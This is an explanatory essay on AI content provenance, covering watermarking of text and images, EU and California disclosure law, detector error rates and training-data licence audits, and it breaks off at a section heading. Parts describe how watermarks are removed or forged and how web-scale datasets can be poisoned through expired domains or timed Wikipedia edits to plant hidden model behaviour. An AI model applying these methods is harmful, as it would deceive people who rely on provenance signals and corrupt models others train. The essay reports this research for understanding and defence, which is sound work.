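SynthID is Google DeepMind's family of watermarks for text, images and audio. In the text version, the model in effect draws several candidates for the next token from its ordinary probabilities. A secret key and the last few tokens determine a pseudo-random score for each candidate. A knockout tournament, in which higher scores tend to win, then decides which candidate the model writes. A detector with the same key recalculates the scores for a finished passage, and in marked text they are higher on average than chance would produce. If all the candidates are the same token, as they nearly always would be after "2 + 2 =",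 the tournament has no effect on which token the model writes.

Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares text watermarking to playing Monopoly with successive digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look random to the players, but someone who knows pi and has a list of the moves can work out where they came from. Anthropic, which adopted a version of SynthID for its Claude models, cites a trial in which Google gave some Gemini users watermarked answers and found no significant difference in their thumbs-up ratings.

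A watermark can change a model's choices without changing what the model tends to write. Li Xiang, lead author of OpenAI's paper on its own text watermark, textGrain, gave an example in an interview with 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. Suppose a model would complete "the weather today is very" with "warm" half the time and "cold" half the time. Half of all possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70 per cent, and the other half lower it to 30 per cent. Averaged over all the keys, the two words are still equally likely. But the company uses a particular key, and a detector with that key can work out which word it favours at each choice.

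A picture has far more room for a hidden signal than a paragraph does. SynthID uses a neural network to hide a pattern in the pixels after the model has made the picture. Meta's open-source Pixel Seal works on the same principle and hides 256 bits in each picture. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026), its decoder got 99.9 per cent of the bits right on marked images and 50.2 per cent on unmarked ones, about what coin tosses would give. The researchers counted a watermark as present if at least 75 per cent of the bits, or 192 of the 256, were right. Under the formula for favoured words, that threshold gives a z of 8, which chance would practically never produce.

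### Who marks what, and who can check

Google marks text from the Gemini app and website with SynthID, according to Search Engine Journal. OpenAI has used SynthID on images since May 2026 and on audio since July. On 5 October, it announced that it would add a text watermark called textGrain to eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the European Union over the following weeks. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that business customers anywhere can switch it on for some models. Anthropic marks text from Claude models launched since 2 August 2026 and is adding older models. It marks text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the marking to one region. Image files from Claude get a signed credential but no watermark. On 2 December, the French company Mistral published its own text watermark in *Keyrings and TextOrca*.

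Far fewer people can check for these marks than receive marked text. OpenAI has a public page for checking images and audio, but only approved researchers and expert organisations can use its text detector, and Anthropic offers text detection to eligible organisations in a private preview. Such limits have a security reason, since an attacker with unlimited access to a detector can keep testing whether attempts to remove or forge a watermark have worked. Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards, such as multiple watermarks, before a company opens a detector to the public.

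An outsider without the key can do little to check for a watermark. In September 2026, Desyatirikov tried to establish from Claude's responses alone whether Claude Fable 5.1 carried the watermark that Anthropic said it did (*Watermark Claims Under Test*). A published test detected the watermark that Desyatirikov had put in a small open model, but it detected none in Fable in any of ten initial configurations. This does not show that Anthropic's statement was false, because Desyatirikov found that one small software choice about how to treat the user's prompt can hide a working watermark from the test.

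A redesigned test found a shift in Fable's word choices that was missing from two older Claude models. But Fable had refused 44 per cent of the requests, in a pattern that broke rules Desyatirikov had set in advance, so under those rules the result was "inconclusive". An open model with no watermark also showed a shift of about the same size. After Anthropic listed the two older models as marked, one of them began to show a shift like Fable's, which makes a watermark the more likely explanation. Still, anyone without the key mostly has to trust a company's claim that its text is marked.

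### What European law requires

Much of this marking exists because of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. Article 50(2) requires providers, the companies that supply generative AI systems, to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format so that software can detect them as artificially generated or manipulated. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) explains that a July 2026 amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, gave providers until 2 December for systems already on the EU market before 2 August. Both dates have passed, so the duty now covers old and new systems.

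*Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Act places separate disclosure duties on deployers, meaning organisations that use AI systems to publish content. These duties cover deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest. The think tank CEPA notes an exception for content that has had genuine human review or editorial control. A newspaper could publish an AI-drafted article without a label if its editors had properly reviewed it, but the provider would still have to mark the draft.

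A voluntary code of practice sets out the details for companies that sign it. Anthropic and Google both signed in July, and Anthropic says around 190 organisations have signed. The United Nations University notes that the code does not cover passages under 200 tokens, because they contain too few word choices for a reliable signal. The code also includes a commitment on detection, which the blogger Goedecke expects will eventually oblige companies to offer free checks to everyone in the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic still restrict access to their text detectors.

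A study for the European Commission (2026) assessed text-marking techniques against five requirements it drew from Article 50: effectiveness, robustness, reliability, accessibility and interoperability. Reliability in the study refers to how consistently a technique marks different kinds of text and how hard the mark is to forge. Archivists use the word differently, and a watermark could score very well on this measure even if every sentence in the marked text were wrong.

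Ball objects that a provider can comply fully even if a person who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. This fairly describes the provider's duty. The deployers' duties are meant to inform people, but they don't apply to a friend who forwards a picture.

### What a detection supports

Suppose an insurance company's website has an article about flood cover, and a detector with Anthropic's key finds a strong signal in it. Much of the article's wording then probably came from a system holding that key. Anthropic says its watermark can only show that Claude was likely involved at some stage.

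Detecting the watermark doesn't reveal who asked for the article. Anthropic says neither the watermark nor the key contains anything about the user, their organisation or their chats. This is partly a design decision, since a 256-bit image watermark could easily hold an account number.

A watermark also can't distinguish writing from heavy editing, because the detector's result depends on who chose the words. If an engineer writes an article in Portuguese and has Claude translate it, Claude chooses every English word and the whole text is marked, although all the ideas are hers. If she writes it in English and asks Claude to correct only the grammar, the few corrections may leave too little signal to detect.

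Detecting a watermark also does not show whether the text is true. A watermark depends on choices between words that would both be acceptable, such as "overcast" and "grey", so it cannot be embedded where only one answer is right. Most of the signal therefore comes from wording that has little effect on accuracy, and a model that confidently invents the terms of an insurance policy can leave as strong a watermark as one that copies them correctly.

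A watermark also gives almost no protection against tampering. Unlike a signature, it usually survives light editing, which is why companies find it useful. If somebody changed "the policy covers flood damage" in the article to "the policy does not cover flood damage", the detector would still find Claude's watermark. In the archivists' terms, the watermark is evidence of part of the article's identity, namely which system it passed through, but not of its integrity.

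### How often an alarm is right

An editor deciding how far to trust a detector's alarm needs to know both the detector's error rates and roughly what share of the incoming items are watermarked.

Suppose a magazine receives 10,000 submissions, of which 200 (2 per cent) carry a watermark. The detector catches 95 per cent of marked texts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, which are roughly OpenAI's figures for 400-token passages about psychology. (At 200 tokens, OpenAI's detector caught about 80 per cent.) The magazine's detector would correctly flag 190 submissions and wrongly flag 98 of the 9,800 unmarked ones. Only about 66 per cent of the 288 flags would be correct, so an editor who rejected every flagged author would treat 98 people unfairly.

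A lower false-alarm rate makes each alarm much more reliable. Mistral reports detecting 91 to 95 per cent of marked text with one false alarm per thousand. At that rate, the magazine would get about ten false alarms, and roughly 95 per cent of its alarms would be right. Nobody outside Anthropic could do this calculation for Claude when the company introduced its watermark. The Next Web (2026) complained in August that Anthropic had published neither a false-alarm rate nor a miss rate.

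Finding no watermark can be weak evidence that an image is not AI-made. Suppose half of all images are AI-made, 40 per cent of those carry a mark, and the detector never makes a mistake. Out of 1,000 images, 300 AI-made images and all 500 others have no mark. The probability that an unmarked image is AI-made is therefore 300 / 800, or 37.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent before the check.

The 40 per cent figure is an assumption, but it may be roughly right. Nemecek and colleagues cite an audit that found adequate watermarking in 38 per cent of the AI image generators surveyed, though the audit counted generators, not the images people make with them. A detector usually looks for one company's watermark, so an image that tests negative may still have come from another company's model. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* applies the same reasoning to student work, where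 a missing watermark does not show that the student wrote the essay.

### Removal and forgery

In OpenAI's own tests, light editing made a text watermark much harder to detect. 樊 reports that the detector caught 92 per cent of 400-token passages before editing, 66 per cent after synonyms had replaced a tenth of the words, and 17 per cent after they had replaced a quarter. If a quarter of the words had been replaced in every marked submission to the magazine, the detector would find 34 of the 200 and still raise 98 false alarms, which would be about three-quarters of all its alarms.

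Ordinary rewriting or translation can remove a watermark without any intent to deceive. Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes its mark and says it is arguable whether the resulting text still counts as AI-generated. This seems right when a person rewrites an article in their own words, but it is less convincing when a second AI model does the rewriting, because the result is entirely AI-generated and may have no detectable mark.

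Image watermarks survive everyday handling, such as compression and cropping, much better than they survive deliberate attempts to remove them. Nemecek and colleagues cite a 2024 competition whose winners removed a variety of image watermarks while keeping the pictures' visual quality high, and a proof that a broad class of invisible image watermarks can be removed.

Some watermarks can also be forged. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) notes that attackers can reverse-engineer some text watermarks and then remove them or put them on other text. Researchers have moved image watermarks from one picture to another, so copying a watermark onto the photograph of the flooded street would be another way to discredit it.

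Watermark statistics do not protect against forgery. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' test calculates how likely a result is if the writer had no knowledge of the favoured lists. A z of 4.9 makes such ignorance very unlikely, but a forger who has worked out part of the lists does know something about them. The rate of one false alarm in 450,000 therefore covers only accidental matches. An investigator has to judge the risk of forgery separately, by considering how well the scheme resists attack and who would gain from a false mark.

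### Is a permanent watermark impossible?

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) argued in *Watermarks in the Sand* that no watermark can be strong, where a strong watermark is one that an attacker with realistic computing power can't erase without noticeably damaging the output. Their proof assumes that the attacker can tell whether a changed text is still a good response to the prompt. It also assumes that the attacker can make random changes that preserve quality at least some of the time, and that enough of these changes can lead from one good response to practically any other.

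If both assumptions hold, the attacker eventually reaches what is effectively a random good response, independent of the watermarked original. A detector that rarely flags unmarked text will therefore rarely flag this response. The argument doesn't depend on how the watermark works, so it also applies to more sophisticated schemes.

Zhang and colleagues defend the first assumption by arguing that judging an answer is no harder than producing one, and should get easier as models improve. The second is harder to defend because some prompts have only one good answer, so no change preserves quality. They reply that watermarking is impossible in those cases anyway, because it also requires several acceptable answers to choose from.

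*Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) disputes that these conditions hold in practice. The proof works only if an attacker can get from any good response to any other in a reasonable number of steps, without passing through a bad one. In the paper's experiments, texts kept traces of their origin after hundreds of edits. Automated judges of quality were right only 77 per cent of the time, so their errors built up. The attack removed the watermark in 26 per cent of attempts, but only 10 per cent succeeded once people checked that the text was still good.

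This is good evidence that one very general attack was slow and clumsy in 2025. The 77 per cent is probably out of date, because models have become much better at judging text since then, as Zhang and colleagues expected. The reply also gives little reason to think watermarks survive ordinary rewording, which needs none of the attack's tools and already defeats OpenAI's detector most of the time once a quarter of the words have changed. For text, at least, it seems safest to rely on a watermark only when nobody has much reason to remove it.

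### When the credential and the watermark disagree

Credentials and watermarks fail in different ways, so it makes sense to check them against each other. Nemecek and colleagues tested this in March 2026 with 500 AI-generated images. They watermarked copies of the images with Pixel Seal and gave some of the copies one of two signed C2PA credentials. One credential disclosed that AI had made the image. The other recorded only an edit in a photo program and omitted the field for AI origin, which the C2PA specification permits.

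Researchers uploaded a watermarked image to Content Credentials Verify, a public validator. The site labeled the image as AI-generated when one credential was attached, but with another it labeled the same pixels as a human edit and didn't mention AI. The site couldn't read the watermark, and the researchers knew of no verification service in use that compared watermarks with credentials.

Their joint check reads both and looks for contradictions. They ran it on 3,500 test cases, including copies that they had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing:

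| Signed credential | Watermark | Test cases | Result of the joint check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 500 | Nothing to go on |
| None | Present | 500 | AI-generated, with no history |
| Discloses AI origin | Present | 500 | AI-generated, and the signals agree |
| Omits AI origin | Present | 2,000 | Contradiction |

The check sorted every case correctly, but once software has read both signals, sorting a case only requires looking up a row in the table. The watermark's survival is more informative, because in the worst case after cropping or a simulated screenshot, the decoder still read 90 per cent of the bits correctly, above the 75 per cent threshold.

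A misleading credential of this kind can be authentic and contain only true statements. Somebody may really have edited the image in a photo program. But the credential is incomplete, and checking its signature cannot reveal what the signer left out. The watermark can reveal the omission because it comes from the system that generated the image, not from the later signer.

The experiment was easier than real life in several ways. Nemecek and colleagues signed the credentials with a certificate they had made themselves, and the public validator showed a warning that the issuer was unrecognised. They expect a certificate from a trusted authority to remove that warning, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also knew which watermark to look for, whereas a picture desk would need access to detectors from Google, Meta and every other company whose models might have made the picture.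 The study used only one watermark, and only on still images.

The test set also contained no genuine photographs with camera credentials, so the study can't show how often the joint check would wrongly flag one. Even a real contradiction can be accidental, for example when a designer receives an AI-made illustration from a colleague, without knowing its origin, and crops it in a photo program. Nemecek and colleagues propose that signing programs check for existing watermarks before they issue a credential, which would catch this mistake.

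The joint check cannot help with an AI image that has a misleading credential and no readable watermark, either because its generator never added one or because the watermark has degraded. Nemecek and colleagues consider this case arguably more dangerous than the contradiction, because the credential is the only signal left.

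## How far can records about training data be believed?

Someone who wants to know what a model was trained on usually has only someone else's description, with no second signal to check, such as the watermark an editor can look for in a doubtful image. Often there isn't even a description. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't Trust the Label* that only 7.1 per cent of models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models and datasets, list their training datasets in the site's data fields.

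Much of what is known about the quality of these descriptions comes from the Data Provenance Initiative, a collective of volunteer researchers. Its first audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023), recorded each dataset's name, web links, languages, tasks, topics, text lengths, licence, text sources, creator institutions and publication date. The publication date gives only the latest time the text could have been written. A fuller record would also include a hash of the files, a description of the filters that removed material, and some account of the annotators who labelled the examples.

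### Who wrote the record, and when

By Duranti's criteria, a record is reliable if a competent person with a duty to get it right, or an interest in doing so, writes it soon after the events as part of a controlled routine. A web crawler's log comes close, because the software records each address and download time as it works. A licence label on Hugging Face usually doesn't, because whoever uploads the dataset fills in the label, and that person may have copied the data from somewhere else. Developers also combine and repackage datasets, so a label may have been copied from an earlier copy.

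The Initiative's own records are careful reconstructions, not records that the datasets' makers kept while they worked. Volunteers read roughly 500 academic papers to find out where the text in each dataset came from. Annotators collected every licence reported for a dataset, looked for one that the authors had attached to the data and not just to the accompanying code, and applied the strictest if they found several. GPT-4 labelled each dataset's topics from a sample of 100 examples. The annotators were competent and had no stake in the answers, but they often worked years after the datasets were made and depended on what the authors had chosen to write down.

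Some reconstructed records are predictions. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) uses a classifier to predict the licences of models that don't declare one. Using only declared licences, the researchers could map 64,669 links between a parent model and a model built from it. Adding predictions raised the total to 141,669, so more than half of the links depend on at least one predicted licence. The predictions could help a lawyer decide where to look first, but they don't establish permission to use a model, which has to come from its owner.

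### What the licence audits found

The 2023 audit covered 44 popular collections, made up of 1,858 text datasets for fine-tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Longpre and colleagues compared the licence they had traced for each dataset with the label on three websites:

| Share of the 1,858 datasets | GitHub | Hugging Face | Papers with Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site gave no licence | 72% | 69% | 70% |
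| Site agreed with the auditors | 43% | 35% | 54% |
| Site was too permissive | 29% | 27% | 16% |

The auditors could not find a licence for about 30 per cent of the datasets. If a site also listed no licence for one of these datasets, it counts as agreeing with the auditors.

On Hugging Face, 505 datasets had licence listings classed as "too permissive", a category that covers several different faults. For 217 of these, the site gave no licence although the authors had restricted the data to non-commercial or academic use. For another 164, the site showed a commercial licence where the auditors found none for the data. The most dangerous mistake for a company, a commercial label on a restricted dataset, affected 122 datasets. That is about 7 per cent of the whole sample, much lower than the headline rate, but it is still bad because it means 122 of the 432 restricted datasets were mislabelled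 this way. The auditors think that contributors often mistook the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data.

All of this tests whether websites copied the dataset authors' statements correctly. Those authors may have had no right to license the material, and the audit notes that most developers assume they own their datasets. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, December 2024), a later audit by the Initiative, examined the terms of the websites and models that the data came from.

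| | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets audited | 3,717 | 95 | 104 |
| Datasets with a non-commercial licence | 25% | 33% | 32% |
| Datasets with no licence or statement of intended use | 19% | 14% | 36% |
| Material with a non-commercial restriction on some source | 99.8% | 78% | 99% |
| Material whose dataset licence is inconsistent with its source's terms | 79% | 55% | 65% |

The last two rows measure text in tokens, and speech and video in hours. For text, the restriction often comes from OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' output to build competing models. For speech and video, it often comes from YouTube, which supplied about 70 per cent of the hours and bars outsiders from crawling it.

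A dataset counts towards the 99.8 per cent figure even if only one of its many sources is restricted, and the auditors leave open whether such restrictions are enforceable. OpenAI's terms may not bind a developer who downloaded the text from a third party and never agreed to them. The audit does establish that a developer who reads only the dataset's licence will usually miss conditions that someone upstream tried to set.

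*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences from datasets to models and then to the applications that use them. It covered 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5 per cent of the steps from a model to an application, the application's developers replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones.

Even permissive licences have conditions, chiefly that anyone who passes the material on must include the licence text and the copyright notice. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* that 96.5 per cent of permissively labelled datasets lacked the licence text. Only 2.3 per cent had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2 per cent of the applications in the same audit. Many of these omissions are probably clerical, and the people who applied the labels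 may well have meant what they say. But a company that relies on a label with no licence text or named owner has little evidence to show a court.

In *Don't Trust the Label* (July 2026), the group's largest study of whole chains, Jewitt and colleagues traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application. Of these, 62.3 per cent included at least one item with no declared licence. Where every item had a licence, permissive terms survived to the application 95.1 per cent of the time, compared with less than 7 per cent for every category of licence with stronger obligations.

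One example is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small language model that 1,656 applications use. Its label is Apache-2.0, a permissive licence, but of its 21 declared training datasets, nine have no licence and three require anything derived from them to keep the same terms. Another example is StarCoder, a code-writing model whose licence prohibits certain uses. Of the 321 applications that use it and declare a licence, 314 dropped StarCoder's terms. A developer who builds on one of those 314 would not learn about the prohibitions from its label.

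These percentages count chains, so a popular dataset counts once for every chain that leads from it. A tenth of the unlicensed datasets account for 89.5 per cent of the cases in which a model gained a definite licence that its data lacked, so properly documenting a few famous datasets would help a great deal. The study covers only models that declare their training data. It also isn't settled that a model must inherit the licence of its training data, so dropping a licence loses the record of someone's conditions but only sometimes breaches them.

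A dataset's licence label can be false. Books3 contained 196,640 books from a pirate library and circulated under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, even though the rights holders had not given permission. Signing or timestamping the label would not have made it true.

### When the data changes after the record is written

A record can also be accurate when written but wrong by the time people use the dataset. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker could exploit this. Many image datasets are too large or too legally risky to distribute, so their makers publish a list of web addresses with a caption for each, and users download the images themselves.

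In what the researchers called *split-view poisoning*, the attacker searches the dataset's published list of image addresses for expired web domains, which anyone can buy. The attacker buys one and puts a different picture at the old address. Everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets a different image from the one its maker saw, even though the list hasn't changed.

Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60. For $1,000, the attacker could have controlled between 0.02 and 0.79 per cent of each of the ten datasets examined. Earlier experiments had planted hidden behaviour in models by poisoning as little as 0.001 per cent of the data, though in some of them the attacker could change captions as well as images. At the time, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

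Dataset makers can guard against altered images by publishing a hash of every image along with its address. The downloading program computes the hash of each file it receives and discards any that don't match. The makers of six of the ten datasets adopted such checks after the researchers contacted them. However, the checks also discard harmless images that a website has resized or re-compressed.

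A hash only checks that the user's copy matches the maker's, so it can't help if the maker's copy was bad. The same paper describes a second attack, *frontrunning*, that exploits this. Wikipedia periodically publishes a snapshot of all its articles, copying them in an order so predictable that an attacker can work out to the minute when a given page will be copied. The attacker edits the page just before that. Volunteers may undo the edit a few minutes later, but the snapshot keeps it. Every user then downloads the same vandalised article, with a matching hash. The paper proposes that Wikipedia copy pages in random order, or wait before publishing and apply the volunteers' corrections.

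A dataset can contain harmful material even if no attacker has altered it. Investigators at Stanford found child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion image addresses. A matching hash for each of those images would have confirmed only that the user had received the same image the dataset's makers had indexed.

Some website owners now feed corrupted content to crawlers to resist AI companies' use of their pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) looks for the output of their tools in Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages from which many training datasets come. One tool, Poison Fountain, produces material such as valid computer code with part of its logic reversed. It generates new content for every request, so no list of known bad hashes can identify it. The researchers instead established its presence from crawl records, which show the address each page came from.

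### Letting the training platform write the record

A software *bill of materials* lists the components in a program. An AI bill of materials also lists a model's datasets, settings and software. If the developer fills it in by hand, it is no more reliable than a model card, the description of a model that its developer usually writes. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that fills in the list instead of leaving this to the developer.

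An engineer sends the platform a dataset, an untrained or base model, and settings such as the number of passes through the data. The engineer can't run any other code on the platform. The platform trains the model in an isolated environment and records the inputs, settings, software and results during the run. Afterwards it hashes all the files, writes the bill of materials and signs it with its own key. Anyone with the public key can later check that the bill hasn't been changed and that a given dataset or model is the one listed. Writing the bill took about 0.4 seconds, for training runs that lasted from 13 seconds to four minutes.

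This is much closer to controlled creation than anything in the licence audits. The record-keeper observes the event, records it at the time, follows a fixed procedure and doesn't gain from a flattering answer, as long as someone independent runs the platform. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back it.

The guarantee covers only what happens after the dataset arrives. Poisoned or biased data in a valid format passes every check, as the researchers acknowledge. They also suggest that the bill could record consent and licensing as "explicit, verifiable fields", but "verifiable" seems too generous. The platform can verify that nobody has changed the licence field since training, but not that anyone granted the licence. If the engineer uploaded Books3 and entered "MIT" as its licence, the platform would sign the false entry.

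AIBoMGen is also a demonstration, far from a service a large developer could use. It supports only simple classification and regression tasks in one software framework. Most serious projects need custom training code, which would break its security. Other researchers are working on cryptographic proofs that a developer used the data it declared, without handing the whole training job to a trusted platform.

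Some of what the platform captures is what archivists call *paradata*. *Tracking the Functions of AI as Paradata & Pursuing Archival Accountability* (Davet, Hamidzadeh and colleagues, 2022) defines this as information about the procedures and tools that people used to create or process a resource, and about the people who carried out those procedures. The paper concerns archives that use AI to sort or describe their holdings, but the idea applies equally well to training data. For a web dataset, the paradata would include the version of the filtering program, the score below which it deleted a page, and the instructions for annotators. *Archivist in the machine* (Davet, Hamidzadeh and Franks, 2023) reports that researchers already collect various kinds of paradata in their machine-learning experiments, without necessarily using the word.

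Paradata lets a reader judge a record that nobody can check directly. A reader learns little from being told only that a dataset's makers removed "toxic" text, but a reader who has the word list they used can see that it would also delete a support forum for abuse survivors. AIBoMGen thoroughly records the tools used in training, but not what people did to the data beforehand.

### What a list of owners leaves out

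Critics drawing on archival theory also make a more basic objection, that these records reduce provenance to a search for a rights holder. In the Initiative's 2023 scheme, a dataset's "creators" are the institutions that released it, and much of the effort goes into finding out who can license the material. This leaves little room for the annotators whose judgements became the labels, or for the people the data describes.

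Archivists once similarly assigned each body of records to a single creator, but many now take a broader view. The Canadian archivist Tom Nesmith illustrated this view with a fur trader's journal from 1802–03, written on birchbark. The journal could simply be attributed to the trader or the company that employed him, but Nesmith also includes the Aboriginal communities whose practice of writing on birchbark the trader took up, his marriage to an Aboriginal woman, the family that kept the journal, and the editors who turned it into a book almost two centuries later. All of them affected what a reader can learn from it.

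The other part of the criticism is about missing material. Verne Harris, who worked with the South African government's apartheid-era archives, described what survives as a sliver of a sliver, because officials destroyed some records and archivists then chose among the rest. Training datasets go through similar cuts. A crawler reaches only part of the web, some sites block it, and filters remove pages for their language or apparent quality. An accurate list of every source in the final dataset can still fail to show what the filters removed. Some gaps are not faults, because some people choose to keep their writing out.

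The criticism is partly unfair to the Initiative, because its audits trace several stages of a dataset's history and allow for more than one creator. But the criticism is right about annotators and deletions, and both matter in practice. For example, if filtering removed most posts by patients from a medical dataset, a developer would want to know that before using a model trained on it to answer patients' questions.

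It is still useful to look for owners, because permission or refusal has to come from a particular person or organisation. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) studied permissions and refusals across 14,000 web domains that supplied three large training datasets. Site owners state their wishes in their terms of service and in robots.txt, a file that tells named crawlers which pages to avoid. In April 2024, among the largest sources of one dataset, C4, sites holding 25.9 per cent of the text shut out OpenAI's crawlers completely, while sites holding 4.1 per cent shut out Meta's. An investigator has to know the site, the crawler and the date to find out whether a developer respected an owner's wishes.

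C4's text comes from a crawl in April 2019, before most of these refusals existed. In mid-2023, robots.txt files fully barred AI crawlers from about 1 per cent of the text in the three datasets. Less than a year later, the share was 5 to 7 per cent. A record of "no restrictions" could therefore have been true when it was written but misleading for a developer who crawled the same sites again.

So the two sides mostly want different fields in the same record. Recording deletions and annotators wouldn't stop anyone from tracing a licence. But someone would have to fill in the new fields, and the licence audits suggest that people often leave even the existing ones blank.

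### What disclosure laws require

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes a six-page template that asks for general information about the provider and model, then for data sources, divided into public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, user data, synthetic data and others. The template ends with questions about copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content.

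The EU AI Act asks for summaries of training data that are broad rather than technically detailed, to protect trade secrets. According to the website *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, providers give the size of their data in broad bands and answer yes or no for each type of source, and no central register of the summaries exists. The law firm Slaughter and May says providers must publish a summary on their website and wherever they distribute the model, by the time the model goes on the EU market. The duty began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027.

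California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, applies to generative AI systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022. Developers must post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, and when the data was collected. They must also disclose whether the datasets contain copyrighted or personal information, whether they bought or licensed the data, how they cleaned it, and whether they used synthetic data. The act gives no agency a specific power to inspect the datasets and sets no penalty of its own.

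European summaries were slow to appear. Blankvoort and colleagues could find only five by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. In August, the same Dublin research group, the AI Accountability Lab, reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that it had found 39, some only by accident after following several links.

Those summaries left out information that rights holders and safety researchers would need. Most providers said they used Common Crawl but didn't say which version. Common Crawl publishes a new crawl about once a month, so without the version nobody can look up which pages the model might have learned from. None of the providers named the websites they had crawled, although the template asks for domains. Some, including Mistral, didn't name their crawlers, so a website owner couldn't tell which ones to block. Microsoft wrote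 that it "may use" certain measures to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it did.

By late 2026 there were many more documents. The group's regularly updated page, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80 summaries and another 46 models that, on a preliminary analysis, should have one but don't. In August the researchers had found only one Chinese provider with a summary, MiniMax. Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek have since joined it. Of the 64 summaries graded so far, the best come mainly from small or publicly minded developers:

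| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias' Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus | A | A+ |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Microsoft's Phi-4 | D | F |

The grades combine answers to as many as 242 questions about how clear, complete, consistent, correct and usable each document is. A grader who hasn't seen the training data can check a summary's correctness only against the summary itself and other public information, so a developer could earn a high grade with a detailed summary that omitted an embarrassing dataset.

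The Commission can look further. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* says the requests covered copyright as well as safety and cybersecurity. AI Accountability Lab says the AI Office is also investigating whether providers have met their duty to publish summaries.

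As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public case of anyone comparing a company's summary with the data it used. A company answers a request for information with another document of its own, although the possibility of a fine gives it more reason to be accurate than it had when writing a voluntary model card. An outsider who suspects an omission in a summary but has no access to the data has to look for evidence in the model itself.

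## Can a finished model reveal what it was trained on?

Each training example slightly changes a model's *weights*, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. An investigator without a trustworthy record can look for the effects of those changes. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists the verification of training data as an open problem, but investigators can answer some narrower questions well. They can often show that a developer built one model from another. It is much harder to show that a model learned from a particular document, and nobody can prove from the weights alone that it didn't.

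### When a model fits a text too well

*Membership inference* tests whether a particular item was in a model's training data. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so an investigator can run a text through the model and measure how predictable it is. Training makes the training texts more predictable, so unusually high predictability suggests that the text was among them. Anyone can calculate these probabilities for a model with published weights, but many online services withhold them.

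A predictability score means little unless it is compared with scores for similar texts, because a standard legal disclaimer is more predictable to any good model than an experimental poem. Suppose a novelist suspects that a developer trained a model on her book. To estimate how often the test would wrongly flag a novel, an investigator needs similar novels that were certainly not in the training data. Nobody outside the company can rule out that older novels were included. Novels published after the training ended can't have been, but they may be less predictable to the model simply because they mention newer events and use newer slang. A test calibrated on them could flag any older novel, whether or not the model was trained on it. It can also be unclear what counts as training on a book, since the training data may include reviews and fan sites that quote its famous passages.

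Owners can solve the problem of comparison by choosing at random which works to publish, but only if they plan ahead. Suppose a newspaper writes 20 articles, picks ten at random to publish, and keeps the rest private. A year later, a model predicts the text of all ten published articles better than that of any unpublished one. If the model had learned from none of the 20, the chance of this result would be one in 184,756, because there are 184,756 ways to pick ten articles from 20.

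In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) discuss dataset inference, an existing method that also compares a model's performance on training data with its performance on a held-back sample. They object that the method works only while the sample stays private, because a suspect who obtains the sample can train on it too. The newspaper would have the same problem if it published the ten locked-away articles to let others check its result.

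A low score is only weak evidence that a developer didn't use a text. One article among trillions of tokens may leave very little trace, and later training weakens it further.

### Using the order of the training data

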